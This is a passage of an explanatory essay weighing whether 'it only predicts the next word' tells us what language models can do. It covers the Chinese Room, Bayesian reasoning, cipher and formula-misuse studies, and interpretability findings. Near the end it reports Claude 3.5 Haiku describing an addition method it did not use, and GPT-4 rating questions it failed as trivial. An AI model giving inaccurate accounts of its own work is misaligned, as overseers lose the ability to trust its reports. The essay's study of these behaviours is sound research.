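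Another form of the dismissal is "it's just a machine". In the strongest version, cognition is human by definition, so no machine can have it. That is a decision about how to use a word, and it doesn't affect whether a program written by a machine will run. People who hold a milder version accept that machines could have cognition but want a lot of evidence, because of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to read human understanding into a program's output. Hussain and colleagues agree about that danger but point to the opposite bias as well. Studies of "algorithm aversion" have found that people tend to rely on human advisers more than on algorithms that perform equally well or better.

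They also say that people who claim a model only reproduces patterns from its training often don't show how much it relies on memory or why memory is incompatible with cognition, and forget that humans rely on memory in reasoning tasks too. The demand for evidence is fair, but memorization matters more in a dispute about ability than in one about cognition, because a customer who wants new problems solved gains little from a system that repeats the answers to old ones.

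Hussain and colleagues do not apply the label to researchers who report specific failures of language models, or to Bender and Koller and the philosopher John Searle, who give theoretical reasons for their doubts. They say it is an open question whether language models have cognition.

They ask critics to apply the same standards to humans and machines. This is a problem for Bender, who demands in her 2026 article a theory of how a system produces its answers before anyone credits it with a capability. Nobody has a complete theory of how mathematicians find proofs, yet universities hire them for the proofs they have found. Bender could reply that humans resemble one another, so a test that works for one person probably works for others, while a model may pass it in a quite different way. That is a reason to design tests for models carefully, but results can still count as evidence without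 a complete theory.

### Evolution and levels of optimization

Scott Alexander develops the comparison with evolution further in Astral Codex Ten. The human genome cannot contain things that vary from person to person, like a native language or a mother's face. It could in theory contain others, such as how to walk, but Alexander thinks it is too small for that to be worthwhile. Evolution therefore produced brains that learn. Alexander adopts the theory of predictive coding, on which the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next and correcting its errors. For example, a child who hears a teacher say "three plus three is" can best predict the next word by learning to add. In his comparison, AI companies take the place of evolution, and next-token prediction that of predicting the senses. A model's internal procedure need not refer to prediction, just as the child doesn't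 think about prediction when adding.

The comparison with evolution is a good answer to the claim that a simple objective can only produce a simple system. Reproduction is about as simple as an objective can be, and selection for it produced mathematicians. But it also produced oysters and grass, which cannot do mathematics, so the comparison shows only that a system with a simple objective could acquire an ability, not that any particular system has.

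Alexander admits that the popular version of the analogy is "slightly off" because it compares reproduction, the objective of the outer process in humans, with token prediction, the objective of the inner process in AI. In his scheme, reproduction corresponds to AI companies' pursuit of profit, and token prediction to the brain's prediction of sensory input. This corrected version depends on predictive coding being roughly right about the brain. If that theory is wrong, the point about evolution still holds, but the claim that people learn in much the same way as language models loses its support.

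Hussain and colleagues also point out that humans evolved in an environment potentially richer than the text on the internet, and that organisms had to compete for resources. Evolution may therefore have favored cognition more than token prediction does. But they think a model could still acquire cognition, because people with goals wrote most of the training text, and a model that learns to represent those goals can predict the text better.

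One reply to the Astral Codex Ten post argued that prediction also leaves out a person's motives for saying one thing and not another, because people generate and evaluate what they say as well as predict. Reinforcement learning provides a form of evaluation, so trained chatbots resemble people more than base models do, though a reward from a developer is not the same as a motive of one's own.

The comparison can also support doubts about AI. Alexander mentions a monk who decides never to have children, although evolution shaped his brain for reproduction. He describes this as a case far outside the conditions in which the brain works "as intended". If AI is similar, a model may behave in ways its developers did not want when a task differs greatly from its training. Alexander expects each system's history to give it particular strengths and weaknesses.

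Others go further and say that prediction is part of thinking. James Somers, in the New Yorker essay "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking", starts from a definition of thinking as using a compressed model of the world to make predictions, and notes that next-token prediction resembles this. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) similarly describes pattern matching as a key ingredient of intelligence rather than an alternative to it. Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, responds to Somers by urging people to "think inside the box". That advice is compatible with taking results seriously if it means studying how a trained system works and not just quoting its training objective.

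### The exchange between Piper and her readers

Kelsey Piper, writing in The Argument, argues from both training and results. She borrows the term "highbrow misinformation" from Joseph Heath, who used it for climate claims that are rarely technically false but still mislead well-informed readers. She thinks the phrase "just predicts the next word" misleads in the same way.

Piper bases her claims about training on experiments with GPT-2. In one, she told it to say something racist, and it continued her sentence with remarks about people who use racist language. Developers train current chatbots to refuse some requests, which a model can do only if it treats them as requests. Piper concludes that almost all the intelligent behavior people see in AI comes from the work developers do after pretraining.

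The reader who defended Harper replied that post-trained models still output token probabilities, and that almost all the information in a model is already in the base model. Piper and the reader could both be right about where abilities come from. A base model may contain what it needs to name the president in 1880 and still continue with fiction, because an answer rarely follows a fragment like "who was the president in 1880" in its training text. To measure what post-training adds, researchers would have to test the same model on the same tasks before and after post-training.

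*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that a language model predicts the next word, but not that this is a reason to dismiss claims about what it can do. In an agent, the model's predictions can implement a policy, a rule for choosing actions. One example is GeneGPT, which connects the language model Codex to databases at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. It scored 0.83 on GeneTuring, a genomics benchmark, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The underlying models may also have differed, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. But every system in the comparison predicted tokens, so token prediction alone can't explain why their scores differed.

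As part of her argument from results, Piper writes that people will best predict Claude's behavior on almost all computer tasks by expecting it to do what a very smart, very motivated human would do. Unlike "it predicts tokens", this rule can turn out to be wrong. One reader called it hyperbolic. The reader found Claude Code "shockingly good", but wrote that it couldn't really operate software with a graphical interface and needed a lot of help with programs outside its training data. The reader also doubted that Piper would give it a credit card to book flights and hotels.

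Piper's rule also fails to predict that language models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", because a smart person would not make that mistake. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues explain that a model may receive the word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. Someone who knew this could have predicted the mistake, so a description of the mechanism can be useful if it is specific enough.

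The reader who defended Harper also asked where the "flood of software" was if Claude was so good at writing it. This objection is better than the one about tokens because it concerns what the systems have produced.

### What Searle and Block leave open

In 1980, Searle described a thought experiment now called the Chinese Room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by their shapes and follows the rules to write replies, which native speakers cannot tell from those of a fluent speaker. Searle concludes that the person does not understand Chinese, and that a computer would not understand it just by running a program with the same rules.

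Searle assumes that the answers are perfect and argues that understanding could still be missing, so the Chinese Room can't show that a system without understanding will give bad answers. Bender and Koller, by contrast, expect their octopus to fail when A asks for help with the bear. The person in Searle's room would give a Chinese speaker with the same problem good advice. Someone who cites both thought experiments against AI therefore has to choose between them when predicting what a system will do. The Chinese Room doesn't show that language models have any particular ability either, since Searle assumes that the rules work.

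Ned Block, another philosopher, described a different machine in 1981. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and replies with the next line. It could pass for a person for the whole hour, but it only looks up what its programmers wrote. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behavior.

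Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if only two tokens made sense at each step, there would be 2^500 (about 3 × 10^150) sensible texts of 500 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A language model therefore cannot be a lookup table for conversation in general, but it could be one for a particular exam, because the answers to a thousand questions take up little space.

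A customer who only needed answers during the hour would have no reason to complain about Block's machine. After the hour it would have no answers, and nobody could have predicted this from the excellent ones it gave before. Good performance on some tasks therefore doesn't establish how a system will perform on others, which matters for judging practical ability as well as intelligence.

### Weighing the mechanism against a result

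A description of the mechanism and a verified result can both count as evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how to combine them. It starts with the odds that a claim is true before the result is in, called the prior odds. It then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result | ability) / P(result | no ability)

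Suppose someone who knows how language models work gives a 1 per cent probability, or odds of 1:99, to the claim that a model can solve new problems of a certain kind. The model then solves a hard problem, and an expert checks the solution. If a model with the ability would solve this problem 90 per cent of the time, and a model without it would do so 0.09 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1,000. The odds rise to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91 per cent. Someone who started at even odds would now be at 1,000:1. Although the two people disagreed a great deal about the mechanism, both now think the model probably has the ability.

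Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the solution was in the training text and that the model would recall it. A model without the ability would then produce the solution about 30 per cent of the time, and the likelihood ratio drops to about 3. The doubter's odds become 3:99, a probability of about 3 per cent. The person who started at even odds would reach 75 per cent, so the two would still disagree.

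Knowing the mechanism can be a reason for low prior odds. It can also change the likelihood ratio, since someone who knows that a model was trained on much of the public internet has reason to ask whether its training data included the solution.

If someone sets the prior odds that a model has an ability at zero, no result can change them, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. To rule the ability out, the mechanism would have to justify odds of zero. A mathematical proof that a certain architecture cannot solve a certain problem could do that, but "it only predicts the next word" is not such a proof.

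The likelihood ratio also depends on how people choose which results to report. Suppose a company tries its model on 1,000 equally hard problems and announces only that the model solved one. A model without the ability would have about a 59 per cent chance of solving at least one by luck, so the likelihood ratio could be at most about 1.7. The public needs to know about the other 999 attempts to judge the announcement.

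Additional successes add less evidence if they could all have the same explanation, such as memorization. If ten problems come from one exam, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the model memorized the whole exam, then passing all ten gives a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A longer exam would not raise that limit. A problem written after the model's training ended could provide stronger evidence. If success on it has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the doubter's odds go from 1:33 to about 30:1. But the problem has to be different enough from the old ones. As Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues point out, a question that only changes the names in a familiar puzzle may not rule out memorization, and it is hard to say exactly how new a question has to be.

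## The case that training history predicts where models fail

Some researchers accept what language models have achieved but still expect their training to affect which problems they get wrong. The mathematician writing in Scientific American noticed a pattern of this kind when chatbots argued correctly on standard topics but made subtle mistakes on cutting-edge ones. The phrase "it only predicts the next word" is not enough to forecast such failures, because it is equally true of a model's successes. A forecaster has to name the hard inputs before anyone tries them.

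In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) set out and tested a method for using a model's training history to predict where it will fail. "Autoregression" is a technical name for next-token prediction, and the "embers" are the traces they expected it to leave when a model does other tasks.

### From the training problem to a forecast

The method is to ask what problem a system developed to solve, then work out which other problems this would make easy or hard. McCoy and colleagues give an example from biology. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds each year and dig them up months later, while the related scrub jays depend much less on buried food. Anyone who knew this could guess that nutcrackers have better spatial memory, and experiments have confirmed it. The same reasoning can predict weaknesses. The human spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs,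 and holding it upright strains the lower back.

For a language model, the problem consists of the training task, the text the model has to predict, and the architecture. McCoy and colleagues analyzed only pretraining. They conjectured that it shapes a model more than instruction tuning does, because it makes up much more of the training.

"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that models would do better on tasks that appear often in internet text than on equally simple tasks that appear rarely. It also predicted better results when the correct answer is a probable piece of text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is. It predicted these effects even on tasks where a fixed rule determines the correct answer, so probability should make no difference.

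Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" People on online forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers. Decoding a message requires moving each letter back 13 places, which works equally well whether or not the message makes sense.

### How a common wrong word beats a rare right one

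The prediction about probable answers comes from Bayes' rule, applied to the model's choice between possible outputs:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(output) is how probable a text is in general, whatever the input. P(input | output) is how likely that text is to produce this particular message when encoded. For a perfect decoder, only one text fits the message, so P(output) has no effect. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly from examples also gives some probability to texts that are nearly right, so P(output) can affect its answer.

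One of the test sentences in *Embers of Autoregression* includes the phrase "a bridge of their owl". In rot-13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's knowledge of the cipher favors "owl" over "own" by 10:1, but "own" is 50 times as likely as "owl" in ordinary text at that point. The combined odds are 5:1 in favor of "own", the wrong word, so a program that always picks the most probable token would write "own".

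Now suppose the message does say "own". The fit with the cipher still favors the right word by 10:1, and ordinary usage now favors it too, by 50:1. The model gets the answer right at odds of 500:1, though it is no better at the cipher than before. If it knew the cipher well enough to favor the encoded word by 1,000:1, it would also get "owl" right, by 20:1. The argument implies that a word's probability matters less as a model gets better at the task.

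The equation describes the problem the model has to solve. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model calculates these two quantities separately, and researchers need to look inside the model to find the procedure behind an error. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore presents the argument as an analysis at Marr's computational level.

Neural networks generally do better on a task when they have had more examples of it, so a system trained on the same text with a different objective might also do better on frequent tasks. The tendency to favour probable wording is more closely tied to next-word prediction, since pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that people write.

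### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got wrong

McCoy and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on eleven tasks, including ciphers, counting, sorting and multiplication. To get sentences that differed in probability but not in length, they took 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices and used another language model to replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length. They then shuffled the words in the resulting sentences to make the least probable set. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and finally "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

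GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences correctly from rot-13, but only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. It showed similar gaps on other tasks:

| Task | Condition expected to be easier | GPT-4 | Condition expected to be harder | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Shuffled words | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | Result is an ordinary sentence | 97% | Result is shuffled words | 53% |
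| Translate Pig Latin into English | Ordinary sentence | 83% | Shuffled words | 28% |
| Form a word from a list of words | From the first letters | 76% | From the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Apply a formula to a number | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |

GPT-4 handled the formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit better than a formula with no special use. The conversion formula is useful, so examples of it are common on the internet.

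How often people mention each order explains the sorting result better than the difficulty of working backwards does, because it also explains why GPT-4 sorted numbers almost as well in descending order (80 per cent correct) as in ascending order (82 per cent). In a large sample of web text, people mention the two numerical orders about equally often, but they mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order.

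In a test of shift ciphers, GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 would be unlikely to fail at a shift of 2. But shifts of 1 and 3 probably appear more often in the training text, because writers often use a shift of 1 to explain the idea and a shift of 3 is famous for its use by Julius Caesar.

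Frequency did not explain everything. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the sample of web text, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text, which they could not access, may have differed from their sample. Outsiders making this kind of forecast generally have to use other collections of text to estimate what a model was trained on.

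GPT-4 had the information it needed about letters, even though a model does not receive a word letter by letter. It correctly spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 words that its tokenizer treats as single tokens, which is evidence against tokens as another explanation.

The best evidence for the theory is the particular mistakes the models made. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, replaced one word in each with an unlikely word of similar spelling, and encoded the results in rot-13. When decoding these, both models gave the likelier original word more often than the one in the message. GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own" and "collaborating with otters" into "collaborating with others". With a shift of 10, which it could barely decode, it sometimes produced famous lines, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". We would expect this from the equation, because when a model can get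 almost nothing from the input, the general probability of the text determines the output.

People make some of these mistakes too, and often read an implausible sentence as a similar plausible one. McCoy and colleagues expected humans to be less affected on tasks like decoding, but they did not test any human participants.

One result fits the theory less well. Both models got better at the temperature formula when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit, which makes sense if the formula appeared mostly in that context in their training data. But they also improved when the prompt began with an uninformative sentence stating that the task was to return an answer based on an input. McCoy and colleagues count this as sensitivity to wording, which they also expect from a system trained on word sequences. That expectation is vaguer than the others because it leaves open which wording will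 help.

Users could not have predicted these failures by asking GPT-4. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to rate the difficulty of fifteen questions it had answered incorrectly, on a scale from 1 to 10, it rated every question a 1.

The pattern extended beyond OpenAI's models. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 to the models tested and again found that probability influenced accuracy as they had predicted.

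### A model trained to reason

If these weaknesses come from next-word prediction, a model with a lot of other training should have fewer of them. OpenAI trained its model o1 with reinforcement learning to solve reasoning problems by writing out intermediate steps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on o1's September 2024 preview version.

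The probability of the answer still made a large difference to o1's accuracy. On shift ciphers, accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. The model also tended to use more reasoning tokens on improbable answers in all four tasks tested this way.

On five pairs of tasks, o1 did about as well on the rare version as on the common one. For example, it formed words from second letters with 99.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-4. But scores near 100 per cent can hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It decoded ordinary sentences about equally well whether their letters had been shifted by 13 places or by the rarer 12, but when the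 sentences were improbable, it did worse with 12.

The number of reasoning tokens also showed differences that the scores did not. Although o1 was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either first or second letters, it used far more tokens for second letters. It also used more for the rarer cipher, but about the same number for both versions in the other three pairs. For a user, a rare task may therefore mean a slower and more expensive answer rather than a wrong one.

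McCoy and colleagues say these results fit their approach, because reinforcement learning should improve o1's reasoning while earlier training on text should still affect its behavior. That is reasonable, but a theory with two opposing influences can explain almost any mix of improvement and remaining error. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted how much of the gap a given amount of reinforcement learning removes, which McCoy and colleagues do not estimate.

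### Hints from newer models

Searches turned up no repeat of the probability tests on models released in 2025 or 2026, so the size of the effect in current systems is unclear, though a few related results give some indication.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved a shift-cipher decoding task but often questioned its answer because it "does not make sense in English". This hesitation is consistent with a pull towards ordinary text. R1 also failed in all five attempts to encode one text with a shift of 3, although it wrote correct intermediate steps. Five attempts at one text are too few to estimate a general failure rate, and they don't show whether R1 would have done better if the correct answer had been more probable text.

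In *CipherBank* (2025), all the models made many errors when decrypting names encrypted with two of the ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so this also fits the prediction. A proper test would compare the names with common words of the same length.

By contrast, a well-known weakness at counting letters has nearly disappeared. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models answered 80.3 per cent of letter-counting questions correctly without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with high reasoning. Two Claude models made no mistakes in 500 attempts even without reasoning. These questions did not compare common answers with rare ones, but when a model makes no errors, its accuracy does not vary with how probable the answer is.

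### Formulas used outside their range

Few people work with ciphers or shuffled sentences. In *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in science, whether models apply a familiar formula in conditions where it no longer holds.

One of their examples is the effect of carbon dioxide on the Earth's energy balance, which is about 5.35 × ln(C/C₀) watts per square meter, where C₀ is the starting concentration and C the new one. For small increases, a straight line, 5.35 × (C − C₀)/C₀, is close enough. If the concentration rises from 280 to 290 parts per million, both formulas give about 0.19. If it doubles to 560, the straight line gives 5.35 and the logarithm gives 3.71.

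Ran and colleagues collected 72 such mechanisms from atmospheric science and related fields, and wrote four versions of a problem for each. The standard formula works in the "inside" version but fails in the "outside" version, where they changed one condition. The other two versions repeated the outside problem with an extra sentence, which stated the correct formula in one version and only warned that the standard formula did not apply in the other. The model wrote a program to calculate the answer, and the program's output counted as correct if it was within 5 per cent of the true value.

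Accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower outside the formula's range than inside it. The abstract attributes these losses to "frontier" models, but the figures come from 16 configurations of open models, which anyone can download. Some ran with "thinking" on, meaning the model wrote reasoning tokens before its answer, and some with it off. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M3 lost 12 to 32 points with thinking off.

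Depending on the configuration, 32 to 69 per cent of the open models' wrong answers outside the range were within 2 per cent of the standard formula's result. This resembles writing "own" for "owl" in the cipher tests, but the link to training history is less direct because Ran and colleagues did not count how often each formula appears in training text. Standard formulas are probably more common than their replacements. A student who has practiced with the standard formula might also make the same mistake.

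Stating the correct formula removed most of the loss, while the bare warning recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points. In a separate test on 17 mechanisms, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 23 per cent of outside problems without help, 54 per cent with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97 per cent when given only the right formula. The model could therefore do the calculation but often did not find the right formula.

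Recognizing the problem did not help much either. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged the standard formula invalid in 32 per cent of outside problems and 6 per cent of inside ones, so its judgments were somewhat informative. But its wrong answers matched the standard formula about equally often whether it had just called the formula valid (52 per cent) or invalid (53 per cent). Asking a model to check its assumptions is therefore a poor safeguard if it then calculates in the usual way.

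### What further training repaired

If a model fails because of what it has learned, the obvious remedy is to train it on the problems it gets wrong. Ran and colleagues did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and found that the success of reinforcement learning alone depended heavily on what the models could already do.

The model wrote eight programs for each problem and earned a reward of 1 for each correct one. Training favored programs that scored above the average of their group. If all eight failed, none was above average, and the model learned nothing from that problem. If each program has probability p of being correct, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸. This is about 57 per cent if p is 0.1, but less than 1 per cent if p is 0.001.

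The results roughly fit this pattern. Before training, Qwen3-8B failed all 1,280 attempts at the outside problems for each of 14 mechanisms, and reinforcement learning alone repaired only one of them. It repaired all ten mechanisms on which the model had usually failed but had succeeded in more than a tenth of its attempts. When Ran and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 200 more training steps on eight mechanisms it hadn't learned, it learned none of them. Qwen3.5-9B did better, learning two of the five mechanisms it had never solved before.

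A few worked examples often enabled a model to learn mechanisms that reinforcement learning alone had not taught it. Ran and colleagues took 17 such mechanisms and randomly assigned each one zero, one, two or four examples before further training. The examples were correct programs that Qwen3-8B itself had written when given the formula. Across two runs of the experiment, the model learned the mechanism in 16 of the 26 cases with examples and in none of the eight without. On average, examples raised final accuracy by 61 percentage points. A single example brought accuracy to only 3 per cent at first, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 55 per cent.

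When Ran and colleagues repeated this with another model, Ministral 3 8B, examples raised accuracy by 50 points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −20 to 94, so the result did not meet the standard they had set in advance. Training Qwen3-8B on a sentence that stated the formula, instead of a program that used it, did not clearly help.

The researchers also used one copy of Qwen3-8B, which could see the correct formula, to guide the training of another copy that could not. On seven mechanisms, the second copy went from no correct answers to about 71 per cent. It stayed at zero when the guiding copy saw no formula or the wrong one. The same model overcame most of its earlier failures on these mechanisms after different training, so those failures did not come from a limit built into predicting tokens.

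After the two Qwen models were trained with rewards for correct answers, they calculated better on the mechanisms covered in that training but became worse at saying when the standard formula applied. A model should reject the formula more often outside its valid range than inside it. The gap between those two rejection rates shrank by about 10 points for Qwen3-8B and 15 for Qwen3.5-9B, so a user who relied on these models to flag an invalid formula would have been worse off.

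### Frontier models with thinking on

The same study contains strong evidence against treating formula misuse as a general weakness of current models. Ran and colleagues also tested models on 46 "traps", textbook problems in which they changed one condition so that the original method no longer worked. They kept the traps out of their own models' training data. With thinking on, GPT-5.5 got 98.6 per cent of the traps right and DeepSeek V4 Flash got 97.1 per cent. With thinking off, the two models scored 78.3 and 56.5 per cent respectively.

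With thinking on, both models did slightly better on the traps than on the original textbook problems, where they scored 92.8 and 91.3 per cent. So changing the condition did not seem to make the problems harder for them. Even with thinking off, GPT-5.5 did about as well on the traps as on the originals.

Ran and colleagues report no results on the 72 mechanisms for frontier models with thinking on, so the trap results don't establish how these models would do on them. Thinking did not reliably help the open models on those problems. It cut the loss for Gemma 4 31B from 28 points to 13 but increased it for Qwen3-8B from 31 to 53. Someone who wants to know whether a particular system misuses formulas has to test it with the settings they intend to use.

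### Relative difficulty or a fixed limit

McCoy and colleagues say they are claiming "for LLMs, X is harder than Y", not "LLMs can't do X". This is why they could mostly use simple prompts, even though asking a model to work step by step can improve its score. They could show that shuffled sentences are harder than ordinary ones by testing both in the same way, but to show that a model cannot decode shuffled sentences, they would have had to try every reasonable way of getting it to do so. Anyone who cites GPT-4's 13 per cent as proof that language models cannot decode ciphers is making a claim that McCoy and colleagues rejected.

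Later results are also evidence against a fixed limit. Accuracy on second-letter acronyms rose from 3 per cent with GPT-4 to 99.9 per cent with o1, and small models learned formulas they had never produced before. Training may not remove every such weakness, but a forecast based on training history should state which model and date it applies to, and a direct test of the current system should replace it when the two disagree.

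Such a forecast is most useful for choosing what to test. Suppose a company wants a model to copy the terms of contracts into a database, and the model does well on a sample of ordinary contracts. Most of those contracts allow 30 days for payment, so the result is weak evidence that the model would copy a 29-day term correctly. The cipher results are a reason to include unusual terms in the test and to check whether the model replaces them with usual ones. If the model copies the unusual terms correctly in a large enough test, the company has little reason to worry about the model's training objective.

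Tools can remove some of these difficulties. McCoy and colleagues suggest giving models components that run Python code, and a short program decodes "owl" from rot-13 as easily as "own". But the models in the formula study were already writing programs. The computer did the arithmetic correctly, but the answer was wrong whenever the model had used the wrong formula.

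## What models compute on the way to the next word

In the cipher and formula tests, researchers choose a model's input and record only its output. Much of the disagreement about "just prediction" is about what happens in between. Bender, for example, explains a model's successes by saying that it models which word forms tend to follow which. On that account, a model can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" without computing anything about Texas, because "Austin" often appears in text near "Dallas" and "capital".

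Researchers can test this claim because they can record every number a model computes to produce a token, change any of those numbers, and run the rest of the model to see what happens.

### Reading a representation out, then changing it

The vectors a model computes in its layers are called activations. To find out what information they contain, researchers often train a probe, a small separate program that takes the activations and predicts some fact, such as which country a sentence is about. If the probe correctly predicts the country for sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the country.

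The model may not use that information, though. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare probing to working out a word from the ripples its block letters make when thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could do this, but that doesn't mean the pond represents the word.

Researchers therefore also change the part of a model's activations that seems to represent one thing so that it represents another, and then let the model finish. If the answer changes to match, the representation helps produce the answer. A small change that works is better evidence than a very large one, which can push the model into a state it would never enter by itself.

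A world model is an internal representation of what a text is about that a language model uses to produce its output. For a representation to count as one, someone must be able to read it out of the model, and changing it must change the output to match.

### A model that tracks an Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues ran an early and much-discussed test of this kind. They trained a small model on about 20 million games of Othello, in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. The games were made up of random legal moves. Each was given to the model only as a list of the squares played, with no indication that there was a board, that there were two colors or that discs flip.

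The trained model's most probable move was illegal in only about 0.01 per cent of cases. Memorization could not easily explain this, because Li and colleagues also trained a new model without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on those games was still about 0.02 per cent.

A probe could read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations with an error of about 1.7 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for an untrained model. The researchers then altered the activations to flip a disc and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could reach, which the model could not have seen.

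Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe, which left some doubt about whether the model or the probe had worked out the state of the board. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a much simpler probe succeeds if it is trained to classify pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". The players alternate, so the model had apparently represented the board relative to whoever was about to move. A probe may therefore fail because researchers were looking for the wrong thing.

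The Othello model is a counterexample to the general claim that training on next-token prediction can only produce associations between tokens. It is also some evidence against Bender and Koller's view that form carries too little information for a model to learn the meaning behind it, though they could reply that the model has never connected a token with a physical square. The result comes from a small model trained on one game, so it doesn't establish what a large model does with English.

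### Two steps to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", each of which tends to be active for something a person can recognize, such as Texas or a question about capitals. They traced which features led to a given output token, then checked the result by changing the same features in the original model.

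On the Dallas question, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with those for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing "Dallas" made the model name other state capitals. The trace also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", the kind of association Bender describes, so the model used both this shortcut and the two-step route at once.

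The same study gives evidence that the model doesn't rely purely on word forms. Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. These prompts have almost no word forms in common, yet 20 of the 27 features in the shared part of the procedure were active in all three languages. When the researchers swapped in features for "hot" from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Other changes required unnaturally strong interventions, about six times the normal activation in one case, so the features identified are probably only part of the procedure.

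### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

People sometimes infer that a model cannot plan because it outputs one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected to find improvisation, in which a model writes most of the second line without a plan and picks a rhyming word at the end.

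Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written a word of the second line. They also influenced the words in between, such as "like", which leads naturally to a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time.

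The model still produced one token at a time, so its output can be described as next-token prediction. But the result contradicts the further claim that a model considers only the next token. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the planning.

### Adding by many narrow rules

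Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer as roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits and a memorized table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Most people working on paper would instead add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

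The method suggests how the model could go wrong. If the rough estimate had been 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, so we might expect some answers to be wrong by exactly ten. Lindsey and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

The model also uses this table when the text does not pose an arithmetic question. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active when the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. Replacing the feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998.

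When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process. A model's description of its method is therefore weak evidence about that method, even when the sum is right.

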